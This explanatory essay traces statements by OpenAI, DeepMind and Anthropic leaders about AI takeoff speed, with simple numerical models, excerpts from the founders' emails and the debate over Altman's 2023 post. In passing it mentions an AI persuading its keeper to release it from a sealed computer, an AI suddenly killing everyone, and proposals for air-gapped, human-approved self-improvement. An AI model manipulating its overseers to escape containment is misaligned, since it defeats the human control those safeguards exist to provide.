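# What the leaders of frontier AI companies have said about takeoff speed

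## What takeoff speed means and how a statement about it can be checked

Takeoff speed is how fast artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and how fast the world changes as that happens. The term comes from a small literature of essays, forum posts and a few books. Executives at the companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now make public forecasts of takeoff speed. If the rise takes twenty years, legislatures and safety researchers can watch each stage and respond to it, but if it takes three months, they will have to rely on the rules and safeguards that exist when it starts.

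### Timelines and takeoff

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI advances from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to superintelligence. AGI is AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, though each company words its definition differently. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. People often confuse takeoff speed with timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach a given level, usually AGI. A view on when AGI will arrive does not commit anyone to a view on takeoff speed, and people have held all four combinations of early or late AGI with fast or slow takeoff.

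In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good combined a long timeline with a fast takeoff. He expected to wait up to 35 years for a machine that would then quickly pull ahead of humanity. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, paired a long timeline with a gradual takeoff. OpenAI's leaders argued in 2023 for a short timeline with a slow takeoff, partly because delay might build up a compute overhang, a stock of computing power that a new kind of AI could use all at once. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) extrapolates from new data on research at Anthropic to a short timeline with a fast takeoff, in which superintelligence arrives within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra called this extrapolation naive but took it seriously.

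"Slow" and "fast" have no agreed boundary. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, used "fast" for minutes to days and "slow" for decades or centuries, with months or years in between. Company leaders mostly use "slow" for a rise over years or decades and "fast" for one that takes months or less. Other writers use "slow" to mean smooth, without sudden jumps, and the post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects that a smooth rise may well take less time than a jumpy one. Tom Davidson's model, for example, has a smooth rise, but he predicted that AI would go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and become significantly superhuman within another year. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares such a path to the side of Mount Everest, which is steep even though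 each point is barely higher than the point a millimetre away.

### From Good to Christiano

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". The argument falls short of a proof, although Gizmodo has called it "a simple and elegant proof". Good showed that the machine could design a better one, but not how long the better one would take or whether each further improvement would require more resources than the last, so there may be no explosion.

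Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, borrowed a test from nuclear physics. In a chain reaction, k is the average number of new fissions that each fission sets off, and the reaction grows by itself when k is above one. In *Permitted Possibilities, & Locality* he applied the test to a single AI that modifies itself. He argued that once k passes one, the AI reaches the level of a very smart human, gains insight into intelligence itself and then improves very fast. He ruled out an AI that gets that far and then stalls. He also ruled out a scenario he attributed to the economist Robin Hanson, in which many specialised AIs, none of them better than a person at everything, trade knowledge and skills and improve together across the whole economy.

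If AI improves in the way Hanson was said to expect, the world economy is the natural place to look for a takeoff. In 2018 Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year means 100%. At 3% a year, doubling takes more than two decades, so even a "slow" takeoff would be an upheaval by ordinary standards. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, looked for past cases in which output doubled in some number of years without having already doubled over a period four times as long. He found two apparent cases. The clearer one was between 4000 and 3000 BC, and the other, based on very sparse data, coincided with the beginnings of farming. On those estimates, a fast takeoff in Christiano's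 sense would be the first in about five thousand years.

Yudkowsky rejected economic growth as a measure of takeoff speed. Christiano had described the rival view as one in which growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without passing through 30%. In a written exchange about the essay, Yudkowsky said he expected growth to stay at about 5% until AI suddenly killed everyone, with "never a point with 3000%/year". Economic statistics would give no warning of such a takeoff.

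The forum post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* raises the milder difficulty that AI may improve gradually but barely affect economic output until late. A commenter on it, evidently Christiano himself, gave a simple model in which AI output adds to human output and roughly triples every year. If human output is 100 and AI output runs 1, 4, 11, 33, 100, 300, total output runs 101, 104, 111, 133, 200, 400. The economy first doubles within a year at the last step. Over the four years before that, it grew from 101 to 200, which a little ordinary growth would turn into a full doubling. Tripling is therefore almost exactly on the line between slow and fast takeoff. The commenter had raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%, nearly all of it in worlds close to that line. He still expected people and AI to make each other more productive, which would slow the takeoff, though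 another commenter thought that effect was small enough to ignore.

### Research, capability and daily life

Much of the disagreement about takeoff speed arises because people use one word for three quantities. A speaker who predicts that AI will speed up may mean the pace of AI research (how much useful work researchers do in a month), the pace of AI capability (how quickly the systems improve), or the pace of change in the economy and daily life.

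A progress multiplier is the current pace of progress divided by an earlier baseline pace. At 2x, one year brings as much progress as two years did at the baseline pace. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, put Anthropic's multiplier at 1.9x in November 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. A 2x multiplier means little unless the speaker says what has doubled, because doubling capability takes far more than doubling research work.

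Cotra worked out roughly how much more. Capability grows from two sources, better algorithms and more computing power for training. If each had supplied half of the old growth and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for total growth to double. If algorithms had supplied two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. She allowed a range of two to three, since the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are both uncertain. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments get no extra computing power, labour has to rise by the square of the improvement wanted, which gives a factor of four to nine. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the original amount. Cotra stressed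 that the true figure could be much higher or lower. Even so, an engineer's report of getting ten times as much done may be consistent with a chart showing the same laboratory's models improving twice as fast.

Fast gains in capability are even less certain to change daily life quickly. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), expects AI to reach superhuman level first in fields such as formal mathematics and parts of coding, where it can generate its own practice problems and check its answers almost perfectly without waiting for physical processes or people. Most of the economy has to wait for both, because even with very capable software, hospitals need trial results and builders need permits.

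A chief executive could, without contradicting herself, expect AI to make her researchers ten times as productive within a year and expect national growth to stay near 3% for most of the next decade. She could sincerely tell engineers that the takeoff will be fast and tell a newspaper that life will change gradually. Her growth forecast would look much like Yudkowsky's, though she expects institutions to absorb AI slowly and he expects a catastrophe before the statistics move. Steady growth figures would not show which of them was right.

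### Grades of recursive self-improvement

Most predictions of a fast takeoff rely on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build the next. *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press explainer in Fortune, found that companies define the term differently. Some count any AI contribution to improving a model, while others count only AI that works on this fully autonomously.

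RSI can be divided into grades. At the lowest, AI assists human researchers, for instance by writing code for the next model. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that this had been going on for years. At a higher grade, AI runs most of the research while people supervise. Anthropic describes such work by saying that its model Claude "leads" a task, meaning that Claude completes most of it from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. At the highest grade, full RSI, an AI system builds its successor with no human involvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, October 2026) reported that several leading laboratories attribute most of their new code to AI, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

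Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, divided these grades into two kinds in *Iron Makes Iron* (2026). In "weak recursion" a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself, as iron tools helped smiths make more iron. In "strong recursion" the technology plans and builds its own successor, which as far as anyone knows has never happened. He classifies AI research by who specifies the tasks. If people do, he counts the recursion as weak, however fast it goes. He expected that weak recursion alone could bring faster progress over the following year or so than anyone had yet seen.

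Naam also distinguishes autonomous self-improvement from runaway self-improvement. Four of his five types of self-improvement range from productivity gains for human researchers to full autonomy, and he expects diminishing returns even in the autonomous ones. Only the fifth type is a runaway loop. An AI could therefore build its successor without human help and still take longer to produce each generation than the last.

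### A one-off speed-up and a loop that feeds itself

Two hypothetical laboratories each make one year's worth of progress per year before AI helps with research. AI then doubles the pace at both. The pace stays at 2x at one laboratory, while at the other each year's better models double it again.

| Year | Pace after a one-off speed-up | Total, in years of old progress | Pace in a self-feeding loop | Total, in years of old progress |
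|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2x | 2 | 2x | 2 |
| 2 | 2x | 4 | 4x | 6 |
| 3 | 2x | 6 | 8x | 14 |
| 4 | 2x | 8 | 16x | 30 |

At the end of the first year, nobody could tell the two apart. Carefully measuring a 2x speedup gives good evidence that AI is speeding up research, but it doesn't show whether 4x will follow.

Whether AI progress accelerates depends on whether each gain in AI ability outweighs the rising difficulty of the next gain. Suppose one generation of AI took twelve months to build, and each new generation makes research twice as fast. If each generation needs one and a half times as much work as the last, the next one takes nine months (12 × 1.5 ÷ 2), the one after it just under seven, and the one after that about five. These intervals shrink so fast that an endless series of them adds up to only 48 months. The rate of progress would become infinite at that point, though chip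 supply or the length of experiments would presumably slow it before then. If each generation needs exactly twice the work of the last, every generation takes twelve months. If it needs three times the work, the intervals lengthen to 18 months and then 27, and progress slows even though AI does more of the research every year.

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* discusses these returns, which it calls returns on cognitive reinvestment, and leaves them as an open problem, which they still are. In September 2026 Naam estimated that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He added that he could be wrong, since forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI. Two months later Cotra considered it a reasonable default assumption that models would speed up researchers more and more as they improved.

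### Four questions for any statement

The first question is which speed the speaker means. "Ten times faster" is startling if it describes capability, but much less so if it describes how quickly an engineer finishes a piece of code.

A forecast can be shown to be late only if it includes a date. Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects forecasts of this kind, quotes Good as thinking it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. No one did, so he was wrong. A leader who expects rapid change "soon" has given no date to check. Christiano's definition sets an order of events instead of a deadline, so people can use it to settle an argument about slow and fast takeoff once one of the two doublings has happened, but not to show that a forecast is late.

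The third question is how the speaker, or anyone else, measured the speed. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI tools, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but put the gain in the value of the work at 1.4 to 2 times. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tracked capability on four metrics and found strong evidence of acceleration on three. It also matters whether outsiders can inspect the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative.

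The last thing to check is who the statement was made to. The South Korean daily Kyunghyang Shinmun observed in August 2026 that companies promoting their technical ability and people warning of the danger both bend the term RSI to their own purposes. The same words also carry different risks in different places. Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before it sells shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. A company can be sued over a misleading S-1, so its lawyers have good reason to remove boasts and equally good reason to include every possible warning, whereas a chief executive on a podcast faces neither pressure.

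## What the founders wrote before 2020, in public and in private

Several people who later ran AI companies wrote about a fast takeoff before they had AI products to sell. Shane Legg was then a researcher, Elon Musk ran car and rocket companies, and Sam Altman headed a start-up accelerator. A lawsuit between Musk and Altman later revealed emails in which OpenAI's founders discussed the subject among themselves. The public writing is largely about how self-improving software might take people by surprise, while the emails are mostly about who would control it and contain few statements about speed.

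### Legg in 2011

In 2010 Legg co-founded DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google later bought. The following year he answered questions about AI risk that an interviewer was emailing to experts. He put the chance of human-level AI at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no wars or disasters.

The interviewer also asked how likely such an AI was to make itself massively superhuman within hours, days or five years. Legg gave no probabilities. He thought that the people who had built the system would probably scale it up to a clearly superhuman level, and that it would start improving itself only after that. He wrote that this second stage "could be very fast, could be impossible" and that "we just don't know", because even the best possible algorithms might gain less and less intelligence from extra computing power.

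In I. J. Good's argument, the first ultraintelligent machine designs its successor. Legg instead expected people to carry out the first step beyond human level, so they would at least know that it was happening. Asked about the chance of human extinction within a year or so of human-level AI, he said "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate. He also worried that companies and governments might secretly panic and start an arms race once mainstream researchers took the risk seriously.

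### Musk's warnings and Altman's two posts

In August 2014 Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that with AI "we are summoning the demon". Neither remark was about speed, but he addressed it in November in a comment on the website Edge that soon disappeared. He wrote that progress was close to exponential, that people without contact with groups like DeepMind had no idea how fast it was, and that something seriously dangerous could happen within five years, or ten at most. He did not describe the takeoff itself. Musk also gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute to pass on to researchers, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015).

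Altman published two blog posts on what he called superhuman machine intelligence while he was president of Y Combinator, which funds and advises startups. The second came out in the first week of March 2015, according to Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015). In *Machine intelligence, part 1* he called such an intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He wrote that progress might look slow and then "all of a sudden go vertical", but in the same sentence he allowed that it might be so gradual that "we may barely perceive it happening", so his prediction fits both a fast and a slow takeoff.

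Altman had several reasons for expecting surprise. People tend to decide that a problem never needed real intelligence once a program solves it, as they did with chess, so they underrate how far AI has come. Human brains look much like chimpanzee brains but can do vastly more, so a small change in design might greatly increase ability. And intelligence might come from a few simple algorithms running on a lot of computing power, in which case researchers could be "one algorithm away". That last reason amounts to a fear of a compute overhang, though Altman did not use the term.

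Altman's mathematics was looser. He called progress a "double exponential function", because programs and computers were improving exponentially and self-improving software would also improve itself exponentially. But multiplying two exponential trends only gives a steeper exponential. If each doubles every year, the product quadruples every year, and that rate never changes. A double exponential needs a growth rate that itself keeps growing, as it would if each improvement sped up the next. If AI ability had been doubling annually and the pace then doubled every year, with two doublings in the first year, four in the second and so on, AI would be about a billion times as able after four years. If the pace doubled only once, it would be 256 times as able. Altman wrote that recursive self-improvement was "a powerful force", but he did not argue that each round would make the next one faster.

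In the second post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman asked governments to regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence, which he still thought was probably decades away. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Past a certain checkpoint, governments could require developers to work only on computers cut off from any network, to let outsiders review parts of the code, and to have a human approve each iteration of self-improving software.

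Requiring human approval would affect takeoff speed most directly. If a program could rewrite itself in an hour but a reviewer needed a week, each round would take at least a week. Company leaders discussed human checks of this kind again in 2026. Altman doubted that his safeguards would stop anything except accidental errors, because "humans will always be the weak link", and he pointed to thought experiments in which an AI on a sealed computer persuades its keeper to let it out.

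These posts are about as close to disinterested as anything Altman has written on the subject. He generally thought technology was over-regulated, yet he was asking for regulation of an industry in which he did not yet have a company. But within three months he proposed an AI laboratory to Musk. In June 2015 he told Musk that he would hold back a public letter on regulation until the laboratory was under way, then release it with a message that began "now that we are doing this".

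### How the emails became public

That June email comes from *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation that marks which messages came from court papers and which from OpenAI. Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 over its move away from nonprofit status. OpenAI responded with two posts that quoted his old emails, one in March 2024 and a longer one that December. Engadget wrote in *OpenAI published more of Elon Musk's emails* that it was "pretty clear what OpenAI is trying to do". A jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

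Both sides were looking for messages about profit and control. What the founders wrote about takeoff survives mainly in messages that also dealt with one of those subjects, and some passages are redacted. The founders also settled much by phone or in person. When Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, sent Musk a plan for the organisation's future in July 2017, Musk replied that they should talk at the weekend. So if the emails don't mention takeoff, that is weak evidence that the founders ignored it.

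The messages that do mention it are better evidence, because they carry dates and their writers did not expect the public to read them. But the writers still wanted things from their readers. Several of the most dramatic forecasts went to Musk, OpenAI's largest early donor, along with a request for money. Musk himself told Altman in December 2015 that the whole point of the launch announcement was "to attract top talent".

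### Being first, and being open

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" under Y Combinator. A month later he described the project's mission as creating the first general AI and using it to empower individuals, which he called the safest version of the future. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

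Neither man said how fast he expected AI to advance. The emphasis on being first would make most sense if the first general AI soon pulled so far ahead that nobody could catch up. But someone who expected a slow takeoff might also not have wanted Google to own the world's most valuable technology, so the emails do not show which view they held.

OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015 with a promise to spread AI widely. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open* quotes an interview from the time in which Altman argued that many AIs could restrain the occasional bad actor, just as a mostly decent population restrains its criminals. He thought the danger was a single AI "a billion times more powerful than anything else".

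That defence works only if the AIs stay roughly level with one another. In a hard (very sudden) takeoff, the first AI to start improving itself might leave the rest behind before they could react. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, attacked OpenAI's plan six days after the launch. In its parable, a cheap atomic device blows up half the world if its builder makes a mistake. To prevent a monopoly, the elites send every household instructions for building it, and the whole world is destroyed within a week.

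An unnamed correspondent sent Musk the essay on 2 January 2016 and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director. Sutskever replied within the hour with a summary of the essay's argument. Suppose that the takeoff is hard and that making an AI safe takes extra work. If OpenAI published all its research, a reckless group with enough computing power could skip that work, build an unsafe AI and set off the takeoff. Sutskever concluded that as AI came closer, "it will make sense to start being less open", and Musk replied only "Yup".

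Sutskever treated a hard takeoff as a serious enough possibility to shape OpenAI's publication policy, and Musk agreed within five minutes. Sutskever did not say how likely he thought it was. He also considered recruitment as well as safety, adding in brackets that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes".

OpenAI (2024) quoted this exchange against Musk in its March post *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, but the body of the post left out the mention of a hard takeoff and the bracketed remark about recruitment. A reader who saw only the quotation would think the founders were discussing who should benefit from AI, when they were discussing how to keep a dangerous AI out of the wrong hands.

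The founders did not keep this reservation entirely private. In March 2016 Brockman drafted answers for a fact-checker at Wired and showed them to Musk. He wrote that OpenAI might not immediately share a potentially dangerous technology. He also repeated the argument that many AIs could keep a bad actor in check if they had "about the same capabilities". He did not mention that a hard takeoff would make their capabilities unequal.

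### Hardware and a sudden arrival

On 12 July 2017 Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman the most specific forecast in the archive. OpenAI published it in December 2024 in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. Sutskever thought the basic ideas behind neural networks had been right for decades, but computers had been too slow for them. He expected neural network hardware to become ten times faster every year for the next four or five years, and wrote that the world was "not prepared for the drastic changes in capability" that would follow.

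At that rate, hardware would be 10,000 times faster after four years. Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, would give a factor of four. An overnight experiment in 2021 could do as much computing as 27 years of overnight experiments on 2017 hardware. Sutskever wrote that with the right algorithm there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". He expected researchers to find that algorithm within another two to four years, or between 2023 and 2025. He also expected that within three years of his writing, AI would have "completely solved" robotics, proved a long-standing theorem and begun to win programming competitions consistently.

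This is a claim about how abruptly AGI would arrive. A laboratory could reach AGI suddenly and still need ten years to get to superintelligence. But in Sutskever's scenario, a large stock of hardware already exists before the crucial discovery. That hardware could run many copies of a new AGI or train its successor, which is why people who fear a compute overhang expect a fast takeoff.

The forecast also supported a budget request. Sutskever wanted to go from 600 to 5,000 graphics processors as soon as possible, which would cost $12 million to buy, and to more than triple the staff by January 2020. He told Musk that funding was the biggest piece outside OpenAI's direct control. The request doesn't show that the forecast was insincere, but an alarming forecast gave donors more reason to fund OpenAI.

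Musk had used short timelines in a similar way. In February 2016 he told Sutskever, Brockman and Altman that DeepMind's chance of building a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and concluded that OpenAI should urgently hire the best people in the world. Sutskever was more cautious, replying that the field still lacked key ideas and had several hard problems to solve before it reached human-level AI.

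### Who would control AGI

In the summer of 2017 the founders began planning a for-profit company and argued about who should run it. Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, told Musk on 28 August that Brockman and Sutskever's one non-negotiable demand was that no single person should have absolute control of AGI. Musk found this "very annoying". On 13 September he wrote to Sutskever that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He wanted a board of about twelve, or sixteen "if this board really ends up deciding the fate of the world".

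A week later Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that Musk himself feared Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create one. They did not trust a promise to share power later, because once the company was on track to AGI it would matter more than any individual. Musk ended the talks within ten minutes and left the board the following February.

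Nobody in this quarrel said how many months a takeoff would last, but both sides assumed that whoever controlled the first AGI might hold lasting power over everyone else. That assumption fits a fast takeoff much better than one lasting decades, which would give rivals and governments time to catch up or intervene. Still, a smaller lead in a technology this powerful might also have been enough. Brockman did allow for a government role. In July 2017, after Musk sent him a news story about China's AI plans, he laid out a path from nonprofit to for-profit to "Government project (when: ??)".

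The 2026 trial added detail about the struggle over control but little about takeoff speed. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* described a journal entry in which Brockman asked whether he wanted to help bring Musk "to control of the AGI". It also reported that in 2015 Musk had suggested calling the laboratory Freemind, in contrast to what he saw as DeepMind's wish for one ring to rule them all. Jacobs's *Musk vs. OpenAI trial begins with internal emails, AGI governance* reported Musk's testimony that he had not founded his own AI company until 2023 because he had thought "the danger of an apocalypse was too great". He told the court that this view had proved naïve. Musk testified almost a decade after the events, when he owned a competitor.

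### The promise to stop competing

On 2 April 2018 Altman sent Musk a draft of the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that OpenAI planned to publish the following week. In the draft, OpenAI worried that late-stage development of AGI might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be the project having "a better-than-even chance of success in the next 2 years". Musk replied that the draft sounded fine.

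The promise makes more sense the faster AI goes from AGI to superintelligence. Suppose a rival is a year ahead. If that rise takes ten years, OpenAI can reach AGI a year late and still influence most of what follows, so it would lose a lot by giving up, and the world would gain little. If the rise takes three months, it will be over before OpenAI reaches AGI. Continuing to race would then mainly push the leader to skip safety work, and OpenAI's staff would do more good by helping the leader.

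A belief in a fast and decisive takeoff would therefore explain the clause well, but the clause does not prove that OpenAI's leaders held that belief. Racing can make companies careless even if the takeoff is slow. Brockman made roughly that argument to Musk in January 2018, when he wrote that OpenAI would not "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". In the same email he called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool". OpenAI would also decide whether a rival was value-aligned, and it would settle the details case by case.

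OpenAI's bots for the video game Dota were improving fast that spring, and Zilis told Musk on 23 April that this was apparently making people at OpenAI worry that AGI was closer than they had thought. Her account is second-hand, and it again concerns timelines rather than takeoff speed.

The following March, Altman sent Musk a draft announcement, meant partly for investors, of OpenAI LP, a company that would cap its first investors' returns at 100 times their stake. In the draft, OpenAI warned of "AGI's potential to cause rapid change", whether through machines with badly specified goals, malicious people, or "an out-of-control economy" that grew without improving human lives. It expected to raise many billions of dollars, but repeated that it would merge with a suitable rival to avoid a race, even if its investors then got nothing.

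## OpenAI in 2023 and the case for short timelines with a slow takeoff

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022. On 24 February 2023, Altman published OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which set out the company's plans for reaching AGI and going beyond it. The founders' emails had mostly avoided the subject of takeoff speed, but Altman now took a position on it. He thought AGI would be safest if it came soon and then improved slowly. These two aims seem to conflict, since a company that hurries to AGI seems likely to hurry past it as well. Altman's main answer was that computing power would accumulate during a delay, which would make a later takeoff faster.

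### The argument in "Planning for AGI and beyond"

Altman wrote in a footnote that AGI could come soon or far in the future, and that the takeoff from the first AGI to its more powerful successors could be slow or fast. He said many people at OpenAI thought the safest of the four combinations was short timelines with a slow takeoff. He did not say how many years he would call short or slow.

He preferred a slow takeoff because it "gives us more time to figure out empirically how to solve the safety problem". Empirical work matters because, until strong AI exists, researchers can only theorise about how it might misbehave. A year of studying a strong system that is not yet dangerous may therefore teach them more than several years without one. Legislators are in much the same position, because they usually write rules in response to something they can see.

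Altman gave two reasons for wanting AGI soon. One was that short timelines seemed "more amenable to coordination", which he did not explain in the footnote. Hadshar and Lintz, two writers with no connection to OpenAI, gave a fuller argument later that year in a LessWrong post that tried to state the strongest version of the case. In their version, only a handful of companies worked at the frontier in 2023, all of them Western, and most accepted that AI might be dangerous. Agreement would become harder as more companies joined, including Chinese ones. Frontier work also took so much computing power that everyone could see who was doing it, which might not last.

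The other reason was that if AGI came soon, it would have less spare computing power to use (a smaller "compute overhang"), so it could not improve as abruptly.

OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment follows from the value Altman placed on learning, because if safety depends on what people learn during the takeoff, they need systems to learn from. OpenAI would release increasingly powerful models, watch what happened and adjust, so that society could work out what it wanted "while the stakes are relatively low". Altman hoped to minimize the situations in which humanity had only one chance to get things right. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* that OpenAI later rejected the idea of AGI as a sudden breakthrough, and remarked that the new view suited the company's commercial strategy.

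In the post, Altman favored a slow takeoff but expected at least the end of it to be fast. He wrote that progress after the first AGI might continue at the pace of the previous decade for a long time. But he also wrote that an AGI able to speed up its own progress could change the world surprisingly quickly, and that even after a slow start "we expect it to happen pretty quickly in the final stages". He therefore thought that developers would probably need to slow down together at critical moments, and suggested that the most advanced of them might one day have to limit how fast they increased the computing power behind new models.

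### How an overhang would build up

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the computing power available to AI developers grows fourfold every year, whatever they do, and they need only one more algorithm to build AGI. With that algorithm, one unit of computing power is enough for AGI and 64 units are enough for superintelligence. In year 0, one unit is available.

If researchers find the algorithm in year 0, they get AGI at once but must wait three years for the chip supply, which quadruples each year, to reach the 64 units needed for superintelligence. If they find it in year 3, those 64 units already exist, and they can go from AGI to superintelligence as fast as they can train a model.

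| Invented case | AGI | Growth of computing power | Wait for 64 units | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early discovery | Year 0 | 4x a year | 3 years | Year 3 |
| Late discovery | Year 3 | 4x a year | None | Year 3 |
| Early discovery, then a rush to build chips | Year 0 | 8x a year | 2 years | Year 2 |

If computing power keeps growing fourfold a year, superintelligence arrives in year 3 whether researchers find the algorithm early or late. An early discovery gives them three years to study AGI before anything stronger exists. Altman's argument is strongest in this case. If AGI instead attracts enough investment to make computing power grow eightfold a year, superintelligence arrives a year sooner and the takeoff lasts only two years, though that is still longer than after a late discovery.

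The example assumes that chip production doesn't depend on AI, but companies buy AI chips largely because AI products sell. If OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, investors would presumably have paid for fewer chips, and fewer would have been available when a late discovery was made. A large overhang can build up without AI products only if computing gets cheaper for other reasons. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* imagined investors ignoring AI for twenty years while the cost of computing halved every two to three years. Computing would then be 256 times cheaper, and hardware that once cost $7 trillion would cost about $27 billion.

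It also assumes that AGI depends on a discovery, as Sutskever did in 2017 when he wrote of "waking up to AGI". *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* instead uses a framework in which capability rises continuously as developers train with more computing power and improve their algorithms. Each new batch of chips then makes AI somewhat better as it arrives, and few chips go unused until someone makes a discovery. OpenAI's experience was closer to this. Altman noted in the post that scaling had turned out to matter more than the founders expected.

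Finally, the developers in the example use all the available computing power. If someone had built the first AGI in 2023 with 1% of the world's suitable chips, its owner could have expanded it a hundredfold by buying or renting the rest, without any new factories. A commenter on LessWrong made roughly this objection, arguing that if AGI comes before companies have pushed their spending to the limit, the overhang is large because timelines are short. Altman's argument works only if the stock of chips grows faster than the share of it that developers are already using.

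### Soares on the draft

Altman had shown a draft to several outsiders, including Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky had co-founded. Soares later published his comments beside the final text.

He agreed that the final stages would go quickly, but he did not believe that releasing weak systems first would slow or smooth them. The sharp change he expected had little to do with when companies released their products. He also did not think that practice on weak systems would remove the problems that people get only one chance to solve. He told Altman that the policy looked like "a rationalization for continuing to do the fun/cool work". He compared equal access to early AGI to a nuclear bomb in every household, an image very close to the parable in the essay Musk forwarded to his co-founders in 2016.

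He also wrote that if work on capabilities stopped that day, safety researchers would still have many years of catching up to do, for example on understanding how existing models work inside. If he is right, time before AGI is much more valuable than the argument for short timelines implies.

Altman changed some of the wording. The draft called treating safety and capability separately a false dichotomy. Soares warned that if capability kept outpacing safety at anything like the current ratio, "we die", and Altman added that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress had to increase. When Soares called a promise to change plans too vague, Altman specified that he meant plans for continuous deployment. He deleted one sentence after Soares objected that its idea would not work unless the early systems were already very well aligned, meaning that they reliably did what people intended.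 But he left the sentences about a gradual transition and a slower takeoff unchanged. Soares concluded that Altman had accommodated other people's views in the text without changing his position much on the important disagreements.

### Spending time now to gain time later

A week after the post appeared, Scott Alexander (2023), who had written the 2015 essay against OpenAI's openness, responded in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. He compared the post to a hypothetical ExxonMobil statement that promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. He accepted that AI companies had better reasons than an oil company for being careful later, but he thought OpenAI was using up the time that safety researchers needed. Forecasters on Metaculus had recently expected superintelligence around 2043, but after OpenAI's advances they expected it in 2031.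 That left eight years instead of twenty, although Alexander suspected that the forecasters had overreacted.

He also pointed out that the case for gradual adaptation does not support going at full speed. A company that took it seriously would release one model, then wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could before releasing the next. OpenAI had instead launched ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February and planned to announce GPT-4 within months.

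Since OpenAI had not spelled out its reasoning, Alexander reconstructed it. His version of the overhang concerns algorithms more than chips. If people do little research now, many easy improvements will remain undiscovered, and the first AI a bit smarter than a person could find them and become vastly smarter on the hardware it already has. If people find those improvements first, further progress will depend on building bigger computers, which is slow and hard to hide. He also described the argument that a careful company should stay ahead in the race and use its lead to work on safety just before AI becomes dangerous, and the hope that an early accident would frighten the world into acting in time.

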